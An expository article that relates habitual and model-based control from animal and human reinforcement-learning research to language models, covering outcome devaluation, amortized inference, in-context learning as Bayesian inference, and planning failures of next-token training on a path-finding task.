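# Policy, world model and planner in language models: how habitual and model-based control map onto pretrained and reinforcement-tuned transformers

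## Habitual and model-based control, and the levels at which a language model can show them

Habitual and model-based control are two ways an animal, person or program can choose an action. Under habitual control, the agent acts on a stored response, or a stored score for a response, without using a prediction of what the action will lead to this time. For example, someone who has moved house may drive to their old address out of habit. Under model-based control, the agent predicts the outcome of each available action, weighs those outcomes by their current value, and picks the best action, as when a driver hears that a road is closed and works out another route.

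Psychologists drew the distinction between habitual and model-based control from experiments on rats, and theorists of reinforcement learning later gave it a mathematical form. It could apply in several ways to large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A network might store practised responses. It might also store knowledge of how the world responds to actions, and it might or might not use that knowledge to choose its next word. The program that runs the network may also do some of the choosing.

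### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to collect reward. It usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, which is the information available to it, such as its position in a maze. It takes an action a, receives a reward r (a number for how good the immediate result is) and arrives in a new state s′. A transition function P(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R gives the average reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the past affects the future only through the present state. Daw, in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, considers this assumption crucial for solving such tasks efficiently.

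A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A value function estimates the expected total future reward, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. V(s) is the estimate for state s, and Q(s,a) is the estimate for taking action a in that state. A state can have a high value without giving any reward itself, as an empty corridor does if it leads to the cheese.

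A world model is anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A planner is a process that compares possible actions by their predicted outcomes and chooses among them. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works. A planner or policy uses a world model's predictions but is not part of the world model, and a weather emulator can simulate many steps ahead without a planner. They also require a simulator's predicted future to change in a stable and sensible direction when the action changes. A system, including a network trained to predict text, could be good at predicting what usually comes next and still fail this requirement.

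### Stored values and computed values

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps one number for each pair of state and action, and corrects that number after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the prediction error, which is the reward received plus the best value available in the new state, minus the value the agent had expected. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves. Once the values have settled, the agent chooses by looking up the action with the largest value. It keeps a running summary of how much reward has followed each action, but no record of where the action leads or what it yields. Some model-free methods adjust a policy directly instead, making a response more likely when reward follows it, as in the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect.

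The model-based agent keeps P and R, and works out values when it has to choose:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. For each one, the agent takes the reward there plus the value of the best continuation, and weights the total by the probability of arriving. The value of the continuation comes from the same formula applied one step later, so the calculation branches into a tree of possible futures. (Daw credits reward to the state the agent is leaving instead of the one it enters, which does not change the ranking of actions.)

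A model-free agent slowly estimates long-run totals from experience, and can then choose with little computation. A model-based agent only has to learn single steps, but must do more computation when it chooses. This makes it more flexible. If a road closes, it changes one entry in its map, and the next calculation updates every value that depends on that road, as Kool, Cushman and Gershman explain in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. A model-free agent cannot do this, as Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, because the value it stores for an action is a sum over everything that used to follow that action. It never kept the separate terms, so it cannot remove the one that has changed.

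Daw points out that the model-based calculation can update the values of all actions in parallel instead of searching the tree one branch at a time. The formula defines these values in terms of one another, so a neural network can settle on the right ones if it has one unit per state-action pair, transition probabilities as connection strengths and rewards as inputs. A network can therefore compute values from a model without containing anything that looks like step-by-step search, although this design would fail for chess, which has too many positions to give each its own unit.

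### Two levers

Suppose a habitual agent and a model-based agent each have two levers. Lever L gives food, worth 1, and lever R gives juice, worth 0.6. Each press ends the trial, so both formulas reduce to a single step. The habitual agent's stored values start at zero, and its learning rate is 0.1. Each press of L moves Q(L) a tenth of the remaining way to 1, so Q(L) reaches 0.995 after fifty presses. Fifty presses of R bring Q(R) to 0.597. The model-based agent learns that L gives food and R gives juice, and separately learns what food and juice are worth. Both agents prefer L, so an observer could not tell them apart from their behavior.

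The food is then made worthless while neither agent has access to the levers. The model-free agent has not pressed a lever since the change, so its update has not run and Q(L) is still about 1. It therefore keeps pressing L even though the food is now worthless. The model-based agent has changed one entry in its model, the value of food. On the first trial after the change, it computes 0 for L and 0.6 for R, so it switches to R.

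The experimenter has to withhold the outcomes during the test. If the levers still delivered them, each press of L would bring a reward of 0 and reduce Q(L) by a tenth of its current value. After five presses, Q(L) would be 0.59, just below Q(R), and the model-free agent would also switch to R. An experimenter who looked only at later behaviour would see both agents pressing R and could easily credit both with foresight.

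Next, the food regains its original value and the outcomes are swapped, so that L earns juice and R earns food. Both agents see the change before they choose, for instance by watching someone else press. The model-based agent updates its transition entries, computes 0.6 for L and 1 for R, and presses R. The model-free agent has no such entries and presses L. Experience helps it less than before, because each press of L now yields 0.6, so Q(L) falls towards 0.6 from above and never drops below Q(R). An agent that always chose the action with the highest stored value would press L forever, and only an exploratory press of R could reveal that R has improved.

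| Situation, before any new pressing | Stored values (L, R) | Model-free choice | Computed values (L, R) | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 1, 0.6 | L | 1, 0.6 | L |
| Food worthless | 1, 0.6 | L | 0, 0.6 | R |
| Food worth 1 again, levers swapped | 1, 0.6 | L | 0.6, 1 | R |
| Food worthless and levers swapped | 1, 0.6 | L | 0.6, 0 | L |

In the last row the two changes cancel, so lever L is the right choice again. The model-free agent chooses it without having taken account of either change. A correct choice after a change in the world is therefore evidence of model-based control only if the stored values would have led to a different choice.

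### Outcome devaluation in rats and people

Psychologists call the first of these manipulations outcome devaluation. In the rat experiments that Drummond and Niv describe, the animals learn to press a lever for food, with either moderate training (say, four daily sessions) or extensive training (say, fifteen). The experimenters then devalue the food, for example by injecting the rats with lithium chloride after they eat it, which makes them ill. They then return the rats to the lever, deliver no food, and count the presses. Moderately trained rats press much less than before, while extensively trained rats keep pressing.

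The same animal can show both patterns within seconds. In an experiment by Bernard Balleine and colleagues, rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. The experimenters trained the rats when they were hungry and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever but largely stopped pulling the chain. Drummond and Niv explain this by proposing that the brain relies on whichever system has the less uncertain estimate, and that predictions become more uncertain the further ahead they reach. Whatever the explanation, "habitual" is too coarse a description of a whole rat, because one of its actions can be habitual when the next is not.

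Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, ran a devaluation test with people. Ninety online participants played two interleaved games, one for gold coins and one for silver, and paid one cent for each choice. After 200 trials, a notice told them that their container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would earn them nothing. They then played 20 more trials without seeing any results, and each response in the devalued game still cost them a cent. The games were versions of the two-step task, which separately measures how far a person's learning takes account of the task's structure. People who scored higher on that measure were better at withholding responses in the devalued game. The strength of participants' model-free learning showed no relation to how well they withheld those responses.

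This is good evidence that goal-directed action, as measured by devaluation, is associated with model-based learning. It offers very little evidence for the other half of the usual pairing, between habit and model-free learning. Gillan and colleagues also concede that when a person keeps responding, the method cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control, and that both may contribute.

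### Two senses of habit

Part of the trouble is that "habit" has two senses. In the one used so far, a habit is a stored value, or a policy that past rewards have shaped. In an older sense it is a response that has grown strong through repetition, whatever it earned. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a computational model of the older sense. A later modelling study, *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, writes such a rule with a habit strength H for each action:

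H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)] for the action taken

H(s,b) ← H(s,b) + α[0 − H(s,b)] for every other action

H is computed without reward. An agent that runs on H alone fails the devaluation test just as one that runs on Q does, so the test cannot separate the two senses. An experimenter can separate them by varying repetition independently of reward. Suppose the experimenter makes the agent press L fifty times and then R five hundred times, with the original outcomes. The stored values still favour L by 1 to 0.6, but the habit strengths favour R almost completely because the agent has recently been pressing R.

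On this account, model-free and model-based reinforcement learning both belong with goal-directed control, because both choose actions by expected value. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues support this grouping in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* with evidence that model-free and model-based signals largely overlap in the brain, mostly in regions that goal-directed behaviour depends on. Their habit system learns from every action the agent takes, including those the goal-directed system selected. A deliberate choice repeated often enough therefore becomes a habit, which persists for a while after the reasons for the choice have gone.

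Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, adds to the human evidence for the value-free sense of habit by reanalysing seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of them, people learned from feedback which of three actions was correct for each of two to six pictures. They avoided repeating errors when there were few pictures, but hardly did so with six pictures in most of the datasets that tested that many. An agent that lowers an action's value after each failure would still avoid those errors. The best-fitting model combined a fast, forgetful working memory with a slow process that treated "incorrect" feedback exactly like "correct" feedback. On its own, the slow process would only repeat its earlier choices, but when working memory gets enough of the early choices right, it learns a policy much like a value learner's. It can therefore be hard to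 tell from behaviour whether a learner tracks values or copies good choices.

Experiments that vary repetition directly have less consistent results. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that choosing an action more often in training strengthened the habit at test, and that this strength had little to do with value-based measures of habit. By contrast, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that extra repetition did not make people less sensitive to changes in an outcome's value, although they reported that the response felt more automatic. This disagreement is unresolved. Here, "habitual" covers both senses, and "model-free" covers only the sense in which reward shaped the behavior.

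### What a language model is and how it learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, neural networks in which each layer computes a new set of numbers for every position in the text, drawing on the positions before it. A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary program code then draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) defines the whole system by its input and output, as a stochastic function that maps a prompt to a distribution over possible responses.

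Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses a vast body of text, and the training procedure raises the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next. It raises that token's internal score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave it, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. This has the same form as the value-free habit rule, which strengthens what occurred and weakens what did not, without using reward. The resemblance has limits, because the text records people's choices rather than the network's own, and because the network shares its weights across all contexts, whereas a table of habit strengths treats each context separately.

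In reinforcement tuning, which comes after pretraining, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, note that such training also runs over many steps of action in a software environment, where the reward depends on how the whole episode turned out. They compare that setting to an animal experiment because the outcomes depend on the agent's own actions.

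After training, a reply depends on the weights, the context (the text in front of the model) and the random draw. Starting a new conversation clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged, so it is a simple check on whether a learned tendency is stored in the weights or the context. Many models produce written reasoning before the answer, and later forward passes process this text as part of the context. To act in the world, a model also needs a scaffold, which is program code that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web search or a command line, and determines how its outputs are used.

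In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the output of the forward pass is a policy. Every language model is therefore a policy, however it computes its probabilities. At the token level, the transition function is trivial because the next state is the old text with one token added. Predicting a transition takes knowledge only when something outside the model responds, such as when a program returns an error or a customer replies. For questions about planning, it is often better to treat a whole message or tool call as the action.

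### Four levels

Habitual or model-based control could turn up in a language model system at four levels.

| Level | Habitual control would mean | Model-based control would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Updates come from rewards received, or from text that occurred | Updates use predicted consequences of actions |
| Single forward pass | The context calls up a stored response or value | Internal representations of outcomes decide between actions |
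| Generated text | The answer comes straight out, or the reasoning has no effect on it | The text sets out options, predicts results and selects by them |
| Whole system | The scaffold passes on the model's first output | The scaffold gathers candidates, obtains predictions for them and picks |

The four levels in the table differ from the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to language models. Marr's levels describe one system at different degrees of abstraction: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and its physical machinery. The levels in the table are separate processes, and one may plan while another does not.

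The training algorithm and the network it produces are the easiest pair to confuse. "Model-free" describes what the training update uses, not what the trained network computes. In a version of the lever example, the wiring and the values of food and juice vary from day to day, and a sign on the wall shows both. A model-free method trains a network on thousands of such days. The sign is part of the state, reward strengthens whatever the network did, and the training code contains no transition function. Yet a network that reads the sign, works out what each lever will bring and picks the better one earns as much reward as any network can, so training can favour that computation. If a new sign lists food as worthless, such a network switches levers with no change to its weights. Experimenters have found networks that learned to plan from model-free training.

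The behavior in the example could also come from a network that had stored a separate response for each of a great many signs. Such a network would pass any test that used a familiar sign. This makes devaluation tests harder to interpret in language models than in rats. The classic test changes what an outcome is worth while the lever in front of the animal stays the same. Telling a model that the food has gone bad changes the state, because the sentence becomes part of the model's context. Habits can depend on fine details of context, as Drummond and Niv stress, and pretraining text contains many descriptions of people who stop wanting spoiled food. A model could therefore respond correctly to the news without computing what pressing the lever would lead to.

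Schulz and Scheuber propose a test for this problem. One copy of an agent trains briefly on a task in which responses to cues earn rewards, and an identical copy trains at length. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by announcing it or by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase, and tests both copies without feedback. Another copy only reads the training history as text, which shows how much of the behaviour a description alone can produce. They expect behaviour to constrain the answer little, because a simple task has many solutions. They therefore rely mainly on an intervention inside the network, in which the experimenter silences the pathway from cue to response and checks whether the agent becomes sensitive to the outcome's value again. This requires the experimenter to tell the agent's habitual and goal-directed components apart, which may not be possible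 in a transformer.

Generated text and the forward passes that produce it can also show different kinds of control. A model with no planning inside any single pass could still write down two options, predict the result of each and choose between them, with every pass supplying one well-practised step. Conversely, a model might write out a comparison when its choice was already fixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore supplements its behavioural tests in grid worlds with probes, small classifiers that read information out of a network's activations. The probes test for information about the goal both before and after the agent has reasoned. People also commonly mix the two kinds of control across levels. Kool and colleagues describe a commuter who checks the traffic report out of habit and then uses it to plan a route.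 A model that begins every hard problem by reasoning, because training rewarded it for doing so, may be similar.

Scaffolds vary independently of the models inside them. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, contrasts Claude Code and OpenCode, whose loops include a distinct planning phase, with mini-swe-agent, a program of about 100 lines that has none. Running the same network in OpenCode and in mini-swe-agent would produce two systems that differ at the fourth level but have identical weights. Some scaffolds keep plans in files. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that a language agent's stored plans and beliefs get their roles from the surrounding program, which specifies how the model processes them when the agent acts. A file labelled "plan" does not influence the agent's actions if the program never feeds it back to the model. The lack of a planning phase in mini-swe-agent also does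 not show that the model inside it fails to plan, since the model can still compare courses of action in its written reasoning or, conceivably, within a forward pass.

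## Next-token prediction as amortized inference

Calling a language model a policy doesn't explain how it computes its probabilities. On one popular account, it uses amortized inference, in which pretraining fits the network to an enormous number of examples so that a forward pass can quickly approximate an answer that would otherwise take a long calculation. A function that amortizes a calculation can still respond correctly when its goal changes, so amortized inference is not the same as habit, though the two sound similar and people often equate them.

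### Direct and amortized optimization

Let x describe a problem, let y be a possible answer, and let g(y; x) measure how bad that answer is. Direct optimization begins when the problem arrives, and looks for the best answer to it:

y*(x) = argmin_y g(y; x)

Here "argmin" means the value of y that makes g smallest. A chess engine that explores thousands of continuations before each move is a direct optimizer. Amortized optimization instead fits a function f, with adjustable weights φ, to a collection of problems that come with answers:

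φ* = argmin_φ E[L(y*, f_φ(x))]

E is the average over problem-answer pairs, and the loss L penalizes the difference between the function's output and the given answer. Once φ* is fixed, the answer to a new problem x is f_φ*(x), which takes one evaluation and no search.

The direct minimization chooses an answer to the present problem, while the amortized one chooses weights that will serve for all problems, a difference that is easy to miss in the notation. The same distinction applies in Bayesian inference, where the aim is to approximate the posterior p(θ|x), the probability of each value of an unknown quantity θ given the data x. The direct method picks the parameters ψ of an approximating distribution by minimizing KL[q_ψ(θ) ‖ p(θ|x)], where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The amortized method trains a network to take x and output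 ψ. The formula makes no sense if θ stands for both the unknown quantity and the parameters being adjusted. Some versions of these formulas mistakenly maximize a loss instead of minimizing it.

The word "amortized" comes from accounting. According to *Optimization for Amortized Inverse Problems* (2022), the method uses the similarities between problems to spread out the computation needed to solve them. Suppose a search takes one second, a forward pass takes a hundredth of a second, and preparing the examples and training the network takes a million seconds. The network then saves time overall after slightly more than a million problems. Amos (2022) says in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that such methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem afresh.

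The trained function saves computation, but it does the same amount of work on every problem, whereas a direct optimizer can spend longer on hard ones. The trained function also depends on how well it generalizes from its examples. Even with unlimited computation the two methods would differ, because direct optimization would find the best answer under g, while a function trained to predict the answers in a dataset would converge on the distribution of those answers. If nobody in the data would have given the best answer, a perfect predictor gives it almost no probability.

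In reinforcement learning, tree search optimizes directly over actions, and Q-learning produces an amortized value function. "Amortized" describes when the computation took place, while "model-free" means that learning did not use predictions of outcomes, so a system can be amortized without being model-free. For example, a network trained to copy a planner's choices is amortized, but a model-based calculation produced each of its training examples.

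### Three claims about pretraining

Pretraining fits the amortized formula closely. The problem x is a stretch of text, the answer y* is the token that came next, and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave that token. If a context continues with "Polish" 70% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the network gives "Polish" a probability of 0.7. To predict well across all contexts, the network has to use whatever helps predict the next token, such as the language, the subject and the writer's aim. An explicit calculation would have to weigh every hypothesis about these things and average their predictions.

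Discussions of language models often conflate three claims: that pretraining amortizes the inference of what text comes next, that the people who wrote the text did the planning and the network learns the results, and that the network is therefore a habit.

The claim about inference follows almost directly from the loss, and only the quality of the approximation is uncertain. The claim about authors is true of much text. A mystery writer usually chooses the murderer before writing the first clue, and a published proof leaves out the failed attempts. Such text contains the results of planning but little of the planning itself. A network trained on it might reproduce these results only for problems that resemble its training data, or it might learn a computation that produces similar results for new problems.

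The claim that the network is a habit does not follow from either of the others, because the goal can be part of the input, as with the lever-pressing network that read each day's values from a sign. Suppose someone trains f on pairs of maps and destinations, with the best route as the answer. If f generalizes, it gives a good route for a new map and destination, so it cannot be relying on a stored route. This f is amortized but not habitual. If every training problem instead had the same destination, f would still be amortized, but it would also be habitual, because it would keep giving routes to that destination after people stopped wanting to go there.

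Researchers also disagree about whether an amortized function can contain a direct optimizer. If the most accurate way to predict a planner's choice is to do some planning, training may favor weights that do so. The main objection is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop or open new branches, as a tree search does. But nobody has established how much computation a direct optimizer needs, and a search could extend over the generated text even if none fits inside one forward pass. As in the sign example, competent behavior cannot settle the question, so experiments that look for look-ahead inside networks are more informative.

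### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the text in the prompt, with no change to the weights. For example, a model might receive "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, gave the highest probability to "Polish", although nothing in the prompt mentions nationality as the task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this ability is a by-product of predicting ordinary documents. A document tends to keep to one underlying pattern, which they call a concept, and a good predictor has to work out which one. The same inference applies to the examples in a prompt:

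p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt.

Suppose the examples in a prompt can follow only two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation". Before any examples, occupation is nine times as probable. Each example that pairs a name with a nationality is six times as likely under the nationality concept as under the occupation concept. After two such examples, the odds favor nationality by 36 to 9, a probability of 0.8. After three, they are 24 to 1, or 0.96. The network has learned the task in the sense that its predictions have changed, but it already had both concepts before the prompt.

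Real prompts complicate the argument because they are unlike typical pretraining documents. In a biography, "German" would normally be followed by Einstein's occupation, and a jump to Mahatma Gandhi is improbable under any concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still succeed. If each example provides more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions obscure, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and the most probable output becomes the right one. The proof assumes that the network has fitted the pretraining distribution exactly, that a hidden Markov model (a particular kind of statistical process) generates the documents, and that the prompt's concept is among those in pretraining.

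Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with this structure. Transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, both learned in context when trained on it, and this ability depended on the data having latent concepts. The experiments also produced results that the theory did not cover. Larger networks did better in context even when their pretraining loss was the same, and the order of the examples affected accuracy.

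Later experiments made the link to amortization explicit. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes prior-data fitted networks, which train on datasets sampled from a chosen prior and learn to map a dataset directly to the Bayesian prediction. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes a test of similarly trained transformers. Their posteriors were often close to those of slow, high-quality sampling methods, even on datasets unlike those in training. However, *Learning Source Structure* also cites departures from the Bayesian rule on functions outside the families a network was trained on.

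Even a perfect approximation would make errors on a short prompt, because a few examples leave the task uncertain. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) separates this unavoidable error, which only more examples can reduce, from the "Bayes gap", which is the network's distance from the ideal predictor.

The prior that a network learns in training also affects what it approximates. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences of balls drawn from urns, among other tasks. They compared each network with two ideal predictors, a memorizing one that assumes the balls come from one of the urns used in training and a generalizing one that allows for any urn.

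Suppose, to simplify the set-up, that the balls are red or blue and that six of the first eight are red. The generalizing predictor has a prior under which all proportions of red are equally likely. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary ball of each color to the count, so it gives the next ball a 7/10 probability of being red. Now suppose training used only two urns, one 90 percent red and the other 20 percent red. The memorizing predictor assigns almost all its probability to the redder urn and gives red a probability of 0.89. Both calculations are Bayesian, but only the generalizing predictor would do well on an urn that is 70 percent red.

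Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks moved from memorizing to generalizing as the number of training urns increased. At intermediate numbers, a network generalized at first, then switched to memorizing as training continued. The researchers could predict the networks' outputs almost perfectly from a trade-off between each predictor's fit to the data and its complexity. An amortized function can therefore resemble a catalog of familiar cases or a general procedure, and the same architecture can move from one to the other during a single training run.

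*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether large language models do anything like exact Bayesian inference, using a condition that Bayesian predictions must meet when the order of the data is irrelevant. Under this condition, the martingale property, the prediction for the next item must equal the prediction for a later item, averaged over what might come in between. The generalizing predictor in the urn example satisfies it. It gives red a probability of 0.7 for the ninth ball. If the ninth ball is red, it gives red 8/11 for the tenth, and if the ninth is blue, 7/11. The average, 0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11, is 0.7. Imagining a ball adds no information, so it should not change the prediction on average.

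In three experiments with artificial data, Falck and colleagues found violations of the condition in models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The condition held over short runs of generated data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. In their example, a company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the condition, it could lead to a different conclusion depending on which patient it fills in first.

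They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but the evidence shows only that these models do not treat such data as a Bayesian would who knew that order was irrelevant. Order matters a great deal in most text, so a predictor with an accurate posterior over documents might reasonably assign some probability to a trend in a list of numbers, and would then fail the test. *Position* (2026), which compares these results with the successes of purpose-trained networks, similarly suggests that departures from Bayesian inference can come from mixed pretraining data and from the design of the prompt. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) adds that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so behavior that looks Bayesian there could also come from learned heuristics or memorized templates. The paper therefore uses tasks with a known posterior and too many cases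 to memorize.

More recent models can do the calculation if they have room to write it out. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in an artificial laboratory with made-up protein classes, experiments and probabilities, so that remembered facts could not help. Without written reasoning, models relied on amortized inference and generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models, which did the calculation directly in the generated text, computed the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With tools for running code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

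### Next-token predictors as sequence scorers

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025, revised May 2026), Blondel, Sander and colleagues proved that an ideal next-token predictor looks ahead, even though it commits to one token at a time. They compare two ways of defining probabilities for text. An autoregressive model, such as a language model, gives each next token a probability and multiplies these together. An energy-based model gives each complete sequence a score R and makes its probability proportional to exp(R). The energy-based model looks ahead by construction, because it scores only complete sequences.

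The proof converts either kind of model into the other. Let r(s,a) be the part of the sequence's score that comes from adding token a to text s. The autoregressive model needs its own score, q(s,a), which includes the future:

q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s + a)

V(s) = ln Σ exp q(s,a)

Here s + a is the text with the token added, the sum runs over all possible next tokens, and a token that ends the sequence has q = r. The probability of a token is exp(q(s,a) − V(s)). The recursion for q is the soft Bellman equation of reinforcement learning. It has the same form as the model-based formula for Q, except that the logarithm of a sum of exponentials replaces the maximum over next actions. This "soft maximum" is close to the largest score when one option scores far above the rest, and somewhat higher when several options are about equally good.

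A language with two tokens, A and B, and sequences of length two is small enough to work through. Suppose the complete sequences have these scores:

| Sequence | Score R | exp(R) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 1.00 | 0.106 |
| AB | 0 | 1.00 | 0.106 |
| BA | 2 | 7.39 | 0.783 |
| BB | −3 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

If the whole score is placed on the second token, the first token earns nothing by itself. The soft value of starting with A is then ln(1 + 1) = ln 2, or about 0.69, and the soft value of starting with B is ln(7.39 + 0.05), or about 2.01. The first token is therefore B with probability exp(2.01)/(exp(0.69) + exp(2.01)), which is about 0.79. After B, the next token is A with probability 0.993. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the 0.783 in the table.

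B is the more likely first token, with a probability of 0.79, only because the better of its two continuations will almost certainly follow. B also starts the worst sequence, and its two continuations have an average score of −0.5, compared with 0 for A. The predictor's probability for B already reflects how likely each continuation is before it generates the first token.

Explicitly converting sequence scores into next-token scores takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. In principle, training can avoid this explicit conversion. Blondel and colleagues proved that ordinary next-token training and direct training of a sequence scorer have the same minimum, so a network that reached it would have the right q without computing the conversion. They confirmed this with transformers small enough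 to check exactly. They also showed that if no next-token score is off by more than ε, the divergence between the two distributions is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length.

The result refutes the argument that predicting one token at a time inherently cannot take account of the future. It shows much less about a trained network, because the equivalence holds "in function space", which assumes that the model can represent any table of scores and that training finds the best one. Blondel and colleagues state that their proof leaves out optimization and approximation errors. They also note that q has to contain both the local score and the value of every possible future, while the network receives only the past as input.

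The equation also doesn't show that a network contains anything like V. Adding a constant to all the scores at one position leaves the probabilities there unchanged, so many different values fit the same predictor. In the two-token example, the first-token scores could be the logarithms of the final probabilities, ln 0.21 and ln 0.79, with every later value set to zero. The probabilities would still favor B for the same reason. Look-ahead in this sense is a property of the probabilities, so a lookup table could have it.

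The same mathematics applies to reinforcement tuning, whose usual objective has an ideal solution of this sequence-scoring form. The idea of turning one kind of model into the other predates the proof. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes it as "compiling system 2 into system 1", after the psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thought and fast, automatic thought.

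### A path-finding task that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a simple task on which the trained predictor differs from the ideal one. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central node, and one of them ends at the goal. The network receives a shuffled list of the connections, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the path. For example, with connections 3→9, 7→5, 5→2 and 7→3, start 7 and goal 2, the answer is 7, 5, 2. The task is easiest to solve backwards from the goal, because at most one connection leads into each node.

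Networks are usually trained with teacher forcing, which means the input for each prediction contains the correct earlier tokens of the answer, even if the network would have predicted different ones. In the example, the input already contains "7, 5" when the network predicts the final 2, so the network only has to find the connection that starts at 5 and copy its other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The shortcut works for every node except the one after the start, where the network has to choose between paths.

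Once the network has learned the shortcut, predicting the later tokens no longer trains it to work backwards. Only the first choice still requires the full solution, and a chain of steps is very hard to learn from its end result alone. Five steps with ten possible operations each give 100,000 combinations. Getting four steps right scores no better than getting none right, so the network cannot learn the chain gradually.

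Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on up to 200,000 examples. The networks included GPT-2 Large, which was already pretrained on text, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All of them fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right one of d paths about 1/d of the time, the same rate as guessing. When given a wrong first node, they nearly always followed the wrong path to its end, as a network using the shortcut would.

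This differs from the complaint that small errors accumulate. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 200 tokens will contain an error more than 85 percent of the time. A program that checks the output and backtracks could correct such errors if the network's individual predictions are good, but here the first prediction is no better than chance.

Blondel and colleagues reply that the networks failed because training did not reach the minimum of the objective, not because the objective was wrong. This must be right for the distribution as a whole, since a predictor at the minimum would choose the first node correctly. But the networks had reached perfect accuracy on their training examples, so they must have memorized the first nodes of those graphs, which gave them no basis for choosing the first node in new ones. This is the only case so far where "habit" is a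 fair description, because the goal was in the input, but the networks had stored responses to particular graphs instead of learning to use the goal.

The problem disappeared when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write the path backwards from the goal. Even networks trained from scratch learned this version, because each node follows from the one before. A language model could use the same method by writing out the reversed path before its answer. The failure therefore lies in what a network learns to do before it writes anything.

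Changing the training objective can also help. In "teacherless" training, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier tokens with uninformative ones, which made the shortcut impossible. Many networks could not learn the task at all this way, but on some of the easier graphs, networks learned it and generalized. These networks learned the later nodes first, as expected if they were working back from the goal.

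*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies a less drastic method that several leading models already use. During training, the network has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead from the same text. Afterwards, it generates one token at a time from its ordinary output. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, a network trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50 percent accuracy however much data it received. A network trained to predict one extra token reached 100 percent with half a million examples.

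Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on trees that branch at every step, where copying the next connection never suffices. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger networks, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so its benefit does not come only from blocking the shortcut. The gains varied greatly across other problems. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60 to 65 percent when the network predicted seven tokens ahead. On a logic problem called 3-SAT, it rose from 10 to 87 percent.

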